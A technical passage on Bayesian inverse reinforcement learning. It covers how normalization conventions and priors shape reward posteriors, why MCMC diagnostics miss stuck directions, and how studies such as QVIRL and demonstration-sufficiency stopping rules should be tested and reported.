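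Modrák and colleagues recommend the likelihood as a general-purpose quantity to rank. For reward posteriors, the analyst should also rank the position along the flat ridge, because the likelihood is constant there and ranking it can't show that a chain has covered only part of the ridge.

Modrák and colleagues point out that the method cannot detect a mismatch between the model and the process that produced the real data. If the simulated true rewards all have unit norm, a correct sampler for the unit sphere passes, whether or not that constraint is reasonable.

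### Comparing chains along a ridge

The analyst must find the unidentified directions before checking convergence along them. For rankings with linear rewards, these are the directions at right angles to every feature difference, and a standard matrix decomposition provides them. For demonstrations with state-only rewards, the analyst finds the shaping directions from the transition probabilities, by solving for every function h whose expected next value is the same for all actions in each state. In the four-state process, these equations have two independent solutions, which match the two directions found earlier. States that the demonstrator never visited can add more unidentified directions, which a program can find by changing one reward at a time and recording how the gaps between Q-values change in the visited states.

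Checking only single weights can miss a stuck direction, as the following derivation shows. Suppose 64 weights have independent standard normal posteriors. Four long chains start from posterior draws and mix perfectly, except that each keeps the average of its weights almost fixed at its starting value. The stuck direction accounts for only 1/64 of each weight's variance, so R-hat for a single weight is typically about 1.007, below the recommended limit of 1.01. If the average is rescaled to have a posterior standard deviation of 1, and its standard deviation within each chain is only 0.1, its R-hat is about 9.

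The effective sample size (ESS) is more sensitive here, but not reliably so. However long the four chains run, the ESS of a single weight can't exceed 4 × 64 = 256, which is below the recommended 400. With eight chains the limit is 512, and both checks can pass. Scattering the starting points more widely helps. If their spread along the stuck direction is twice the posterior's, R-hat for a single weight rises to about 1.03.

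Vehtari and colleagues explain that when chains start from widely scattered points, the pooled draws tend to overestimate the variance, while the draws within each chain tend to underestimate it. If the two estimates are far apart, the chains need to run longer, and the estimates give a rough range for the true variance.

R-hat cannot detect a region that no chain has visited, because it only compares the chains with each other. In the unit-circle example with 620 of 1,000 answers in favour, four chains all miss one of the two peaks one time in eight. If one peak attracts 95% of random starting points, this happens 81% of the time, whatever the true probabilities of the peaks. ESS cannot detect a missed peak either. Vehtari and colleagues note that when chains are stuck at separate peaks, their ESS estimate is close to the number of peaks found, but it gives no warning when all the chains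 have found the same peak.

The analyst can choose better starting points by using what is known about equivalent rewards. After a chain settles, the analyst can reverse the sign of the reward's unidentified part and start another chain there. On the circle, this leads directly to the second peak. Finding how much probability each peak should have still requires jumps between equivalent rewards or a direct calculation.

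Sampler diagnostics cannot reveal a bad constraint, because they measure only how well the draws represent the posterior the analyst specified. Suppose a program drew independent samples from the posterior on the circle. R-hat would be 1 and the ESS would equal the number of draws, but the samples would still put |w2| at 0.87 ± 0.04, even though no comparison involved the second feature.

### Changing the convention

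An analyst can see the effect of a constraint only by changing it. The derived figures below use the same 1,000 comparisons with β = 1. They compare the probability that the second feature matters more than the first (|w2| > |w1|), which has the same meaning whatever the size of the reward.

| Prior on the two weights | Predicted agreement on the first feature | Probability that the second feature matters more |
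|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of 1 | 62% | 56% |
| L2 norm of 1 | 62% | Over 99.9% |
| Box from −1 to 1 | 62% | 51% |
| Box from −5 to 5 | 62% | 90% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 62% | 63% |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 62% | 87% |

All six versions predict the observed choices equally well. An analyst can report the 62% with confidence, but the last column depends almost entirely on the convention. Widening the box or normal prior changes the answer as much as switching between types of prior does, so the comparison should include at least two widths.

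Changing the norm while keeping β fixed changes the typical log-odds, as in the two versions of Bayesian REX. The analyst should therefore adjust β to keep the log-odds similar, or infer β separately for each version. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the constraint with the effect of assuming a different reliability.

Agreement between the versions is informative only to the extent that the versions differ. All six priors above give a 50% chance that the person likes the second feature, but this agreement is not evidence for that figure, because every one of them is symmetric around zero for the second weight.

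### Drawing the unidentified part directly

The most thorough repair for slow sampling separates the reward into the identified part u and the unidentified part v. A Markov chain then samples only u. For each draw of u, the program draws v independently from the conditional prior p(v | u).

In Bayesian REX, u has at most 11 dimensions and v at least 53. With independent normal priors of equal variance, drawing v means generating 53 normal random numbers. With a unit norm, the program picks a random direction for v and gives it length √(1 − ‖u‖²). Ignoring the restriction on the worst demonstration, the prior for u is then proportional to

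(1 − ‖u‖²)^((k − r)/2 − 1)

where k is the number of features and r the number of identified dimensions. With k = 64 and r = 11, the exponent is 25.5. This formula shows the analyst how strongly the constraint favours a short u, which the phrase "uniform on the sphere" conceals.

Lee and Gustafson measured the benefit in a regression with missing outcomes, where the data can't determine how the missing values differ from the observed ones. With 10,000 observations, a standard sampler took 7,292 seconds to produce 45,000 draws, and its effective sample size (ESS) for the main parameter was as low as 770. Their method took 67 seconds and had an ESS of about 25,000. With only three observations, their method was slower, taking 68 seconds compared with 4 for the standard sampler.

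Draws made under the convenience prior are simple to reweight to the intended prior, because the likelihood depends only on u and cancels from the weights. But the weights become very uneven as the number of parameters grows. When Lee and Gustafson went from one explanatory variable to five, which raises the number of parameters from 7 to 127, the effective sample size fell from about 30,000 to nearly zero.

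The split can also be hard to find. For outcomes that are counts instead of yes or no, Lee and Gustafson had to use an approximate split, with mixed results. The split is easy to find for linear rewards and rankings, because it is exact and a program can compute it. With demonstrations, shaping directions are also exact, but other directions can be weakly determined when a state is visited only a few times, and sampling these still requires a Markov chain.

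Separating the parts doesn't make the prior any more reasonable. It will draw perfectly from an indefensible p(v | u).

### A prior with a stated scale

To avoid artificial certainty from a constraint, the analyst can replace it with a proper prior and state the reason for its width. With independent normal priors of standard deviation σ, the log-odds between two trajectories with feature difference d have standard deviation βσ‖d‖. Suppose the analyst expects the person to choose the better trajectory 90% of the time in a comparison of median difficulty. The median absolute log-odds must then be ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which requires a standard deviation of 3.26. If β = 1 and ‖d‖ is typically 20, σ should be about 0.16.

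Anyone can dispute the 90% figure and repeat the calculation, which is harder to do with a unit norm. But the figure needs a source, such as a pilot study that asks the same person the same questions twice. The prior still determines the spread in every unidentified direction, so the analyst should report that spread as an assumption.

### Reporting what all conventions share, or a range

The third repair is to report only results that don't depend on the convention. Predicted choices of the kind already observed meet this condition if every version fits the data well. With linear rewards, the difference in return between two policies also meets it if the difference in their feature totals is a linear combination of the observed feature differences. If it isn't, the analyst can compute e, the part of the difference in feature totals that no such combination can match. Under an independent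 normal prior, e adds uncertainty with standard deviation σ‖e‖, and further rankings of the same trajectories would not reduce it.

For other quantities, the analyst can report a range. Giacomini and Kitagawa's approach keeps a single prior for u but allows every conditional prior for v that satisfies the model's restrictions. For each posterior draw of u, the program finds the lowest and highest values that the quantity can take. The average of the lowest values is the lower end of the set of posterior means, and the average of the highest values is the upper end. *Identification and Inference Under Narrative Restrictions* (2021) applies this approach to economic models. *SVARs with breaks* (2024) notes that with enough data the set converges to the range of values compatible with the true u, with any gaps filled in.

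Analysts can also report a robust credible interval, which has at least the stated probability under every allowed prior. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) reports such intervals for oil market shocks. It also notes that in some earlier applications, this approach showed that much of the apparent information had come from the conditional prior. The main drawback is computation, since each draw of u requires finding two extremes.

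*Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) studies a problem closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, in which economists infer people's payoffs from their choices over time. It cites a result by Moon and Schorfheide that when the data only partly determine a parameter, ordinary credible sets are too small to have the usual coverage in repeated samples. Drawing inferences about the whole range of compatible values instead resolves this mismatch between credibility and coverage.

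Reporting a range does not remove the effect of a bad constraint, because the allowed set of rewards is still part of the model. On the circle with 620 of 1,000 answers in favour, every conditional prior puts w2 near −0.87 or +0.87. A range from −0.87 to 0.87 would wrongly suggest that the posterior allowed values near zero. In the two-state process with a difference of 1.8, the box restricts the lower reward to between −1 and −0.8, and no choice of conditional prior widens this range. The analyst therefore has to justify the constraint before computing the range.

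Ranges can still guide decisions. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) studies decision-makers who consider several conditional distributions because the data don't determine the relevant parameter. In the earlier example where the agent can move from s1 to s2 or s3, always choosing the same state is worth 4.74 under one reward and 0 under the other. Choosing at random each time is worth 2.37 under both. A cautious analyst who can't consult the demonstrator might prefer the guaranteed 2.37, which doesn't require deciding how probable each reward is.

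### What the QVIRL coverage figures test

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, August 2026) reports one of the few direct tests of whether reward posteriors have the right spread. Its method, QVIRL, fits a joint normal distribution to the optimal Q-values and derives the reward distribution from it. Unlike AVRIL, which makes a single estimate of the Q-values, QVIRL models the correlations between them.

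The test used 100 random 8 × 8 grid worlds. Each cell's reward came from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. A demonstrator with β = 2 provided five trajectories of at most five steps. ValueWalk's 5,000 draws served as the reference posterior.

| Method | True rewards inside 90% intervals | Expert's action probabilities inside 90% intervals | Average log density of the true reward |
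|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | −2.43 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | −2.44 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | −7.57 |

AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow, even though Bajgar and colleagues had tuned it on ten other grid worlds to match ValueWalk as closely as possible. The tuning parameter, λ, controls how tightly AVRIL ties the rewards to its Q-values. In a separate 3 × 3 grid world, AVRIL's posterior was essentially the prior at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.2, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine cells, where ValueWalk's was between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.5, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.001 in eight cells.

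The good results for QVIRL and ValueWalk are evidence that both methods compute the intended posterior accurately. These results don't test whether the convention is right, because the inference used the true β and the same normal distribution that generated the rewards.

Coverage alone is also a weak test here. A program that returned the prior without using the demonstrations would cover 90% of the true rewards, and its average log density would be −2.52. The demonstrations visited at most 25 of the 64 cells, and ValueWalk's log density is only 0.09 better than the prior's. AVRIL with λ low enough to reproduce the prior would have had better coverage than the version Bajgar and colleagues selected for its closeness to ValueWalk.

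Average coverage can also hide errors that cancel. The study made the 10% of cells with the highest rewards terminal, along with about 10% chosen at random, but its prior did not link reward to terminal status. Intervals from the prior alone would cover about 71% of the rewards in terminal cells and 94% in the others, which still averages 90%. Checking the two groups separately would reveal the problem.

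Good coverage of single rewards does not guarantee accurate bounds on policies. Bajgar and colleagues computed policies that maximize the average return over the worst 10% of the posterior, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one scores 100. When evaluated on ValueWalk's posterior samples, QVIRL's policy scored 49.7 on this measure and ValueWalk's scored 62.1. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less accurately than the mean.

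A further experiment varied the β that QVIRL assumed. With little data, assuming a less reliable demonstrator than the real one worked best, and overall, slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. This agrees with Brown and Niekum's results, but the experiment measured the probability assigned to the best action, not the coverage of the intervals.

Other studies also draw the true rewards from the inference prior. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) does so for both a uniform and a normal prior. This is sensible for comparing ways to select demonstrations, as the paper does, but it does not test the effect of the prior.

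### The missing test

A more demanding test would draw the true rewards under one convention, infer them under another, and measure coverage along the unidentified directions.

1. Choose two or more conventions, such as a unit norm, a box and a normal prior, and draw several hundred true rewards from each.
2. Simulate demonstrations or rankings, and adjust β so that the demonstrators are equally reliable under every convention.
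3. Infer each reward under every convention, using samplers that have already passed calibration checks under their own prior.
4. Record how often the 90% intervals contain the true value, both for unidentified quantities and for some that the data determine.

If coverage falls only for the unidentified quantities, the convention has made the posterior more certain about them than the data justify. If it also falls for the determined quantities, which serve as a control, the convention conflicts with the data or the assumed β is wrong.

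The two-feature example shows what to expect. The following table gives the coverage of the central 90% interval for |w2|, derived for unlimited comparisons that involve only the first feature, with β = 1.

| True weights come from | Inference on the unit circle | Inference in the box from −1 to 1 | Inference with standard normals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit circle | 90% | 77% | 96% |
| Box from −1 to 1 | 0% | 90% | 94% |
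| Standard normals | 0% | 62% | 90% |

Every convention looks perfect when the truths are drawn from its own prior. The circle fails completely on the other truths because, once w1 is known exactly, it fixes |w2| at an exact but wrong value. The normal prior does best when the convention is wrong, partly because it is wider, but it would also fail if the truths came from a much wider distribution.

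With many features, average coverage isn't enough to show that the intervals are reliable. Suppose 64 weights have a uniform prior on the unit sphere, and the data contain no information about them. Each 90% interval then runs from about −0.21 to 0.21. If the true reward is a unit vector with four weights of 0.5 and 60 of zero, the intervals contain 94% of the true weights but miss all four nonzero ones. The test should therefore include sparse rewards and check predictions for new comparisons as well as single weights.

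If coverage is 90%, estimating it from 100 true rewards gives a standard error of 3 percentage points, and reducing that to 1.5 takes 400. Cells in the same grid world don't count as independent tests because their rewards are correlated in the posterior.

A credible interval can't be expected to cover truths drawn from a different prior, so low coverage doesn't prove that a convention is wrong. It measures how much an analyst risks by adopting one for convenience, as happens in many of the papers discussed here.

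### Deciding when demonstrations suffice

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward posterior to decide when a robot can stop asking for demonstrations. They measure a policy's loss relative to a policy that acts at random:

normalized loss = (V* − V_robot) / (V* − V_random)

V* is the value of the optimal policy. A normalized loss of 0.3 means the robot falls short of the optimum by 30% of the gap between random and optimal behaviour. The robot computes this loss for every reward drawn from the posterior, estimates an upper bound on the 0.95 VaR as Brown and Niekum did, and stops when the bound falls below a threshold.

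Trinh and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 in grid worlds, a driving task, a lunar landing game and a task in which a robot avoids lava. In the first two, their method needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a rule that checks the robot's policy against held-out demonstrations. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed detections, was near 1, and the difference from the held-out rule's score was not statistically significant. A third rule, which stops when the policy no longer changes, was much less accurate, although it needed slightly fewer demonstrations in the grid worlds and the driving task.

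The method also tolerated some errors by the demonstrator. The robot wrongly declared the demonstrations sufficient less than 5% of the time as long as fewer than about 20% of them were suboptimal. In a study with 11 people and a threshold of 0.3, it needed demonstrations in 22% of states in a grid world and 25% in driving, compared with 45% to 69% for the other two rules. Participants gave its policies higher average ratings, but the difference was not significant.

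The normalized loss entirely removes the distortion caused by reward scale, because multiplying every reward by a positive number changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor. If the assumed β is too high and the posterior compensates by shrinking the differences between rewards, the normalized loss stays the same, so the robot wouldn't stop early for that reason. Potential shaping also cancels, as does adding a constant to the reward in a task that never ends, since the constant shifts all three values equally.

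A wrong β can still change which rewards the posterior favours, not just how large they are. Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating each demonstrator's reliability before collecting demonstrations, but leave this to future work.

Normalized loss has no units, but its distribution still depends on the normalization convention and the prior. Their sampler uses a uniform prior on weights with an L2 norm of 1, and they also rescaled the rewards that participants designed for the driving task to this norm. In the example with 620 of 1,000 answers in favour, if the robot picks one unit of the first feature over one unit of the second, its normalized loss is 0 if w1 is larger and 2 if w2 is. The probability of a loss of 2 is 50% with an L2 norm of 1, 28% with an L1 norm of 1, 26% in the box from −1 to 1 and 31% with standard normal priors.

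Slow sampling is a third remaining problem, because the upper bound on the VaR assumes independent draws. It takes at least 59 independent draws for the largest to be a 95% confidence bound on the 0.95 quantile, so a chain with an ESS of 50 can't provide such a bound, however many draws it contains. Trinh and colleagues cite Ramachandran and Amir's result on rapid mixing, but that theorem covers a shrinking reward box, not the unit sphere.

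The method adjusts the sampler's step size automatically to reach a target share of accepted proposals. As printed, the rule reduces the step size when the chain accepts too many proposals. The usual rule does the opposite, because frequent acceptance means the steps are too small. If the acceptance rate stayed 0.5 above the target, the printed rule would shrink the steps by a factor of more than 10¹³ within 1,000 iterations, and the chain would almost stop moving. The good results suggest the program used the usual rule, but anyone reimplementing the method should check.

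Trinh and colleagues also propose a stopping rule based on percentage improvement over an existing policy, which is the gain in value divided by the existing policy's value. Rescaling the reward doesn't change this percentage, but adding a constant does. If the existing policy has a value of 10 and the new one 12, the improvement is 20%. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to both values and halves the improvement to 10%, although neither policy has changed and the demonstrations are equally likely under both rewards.
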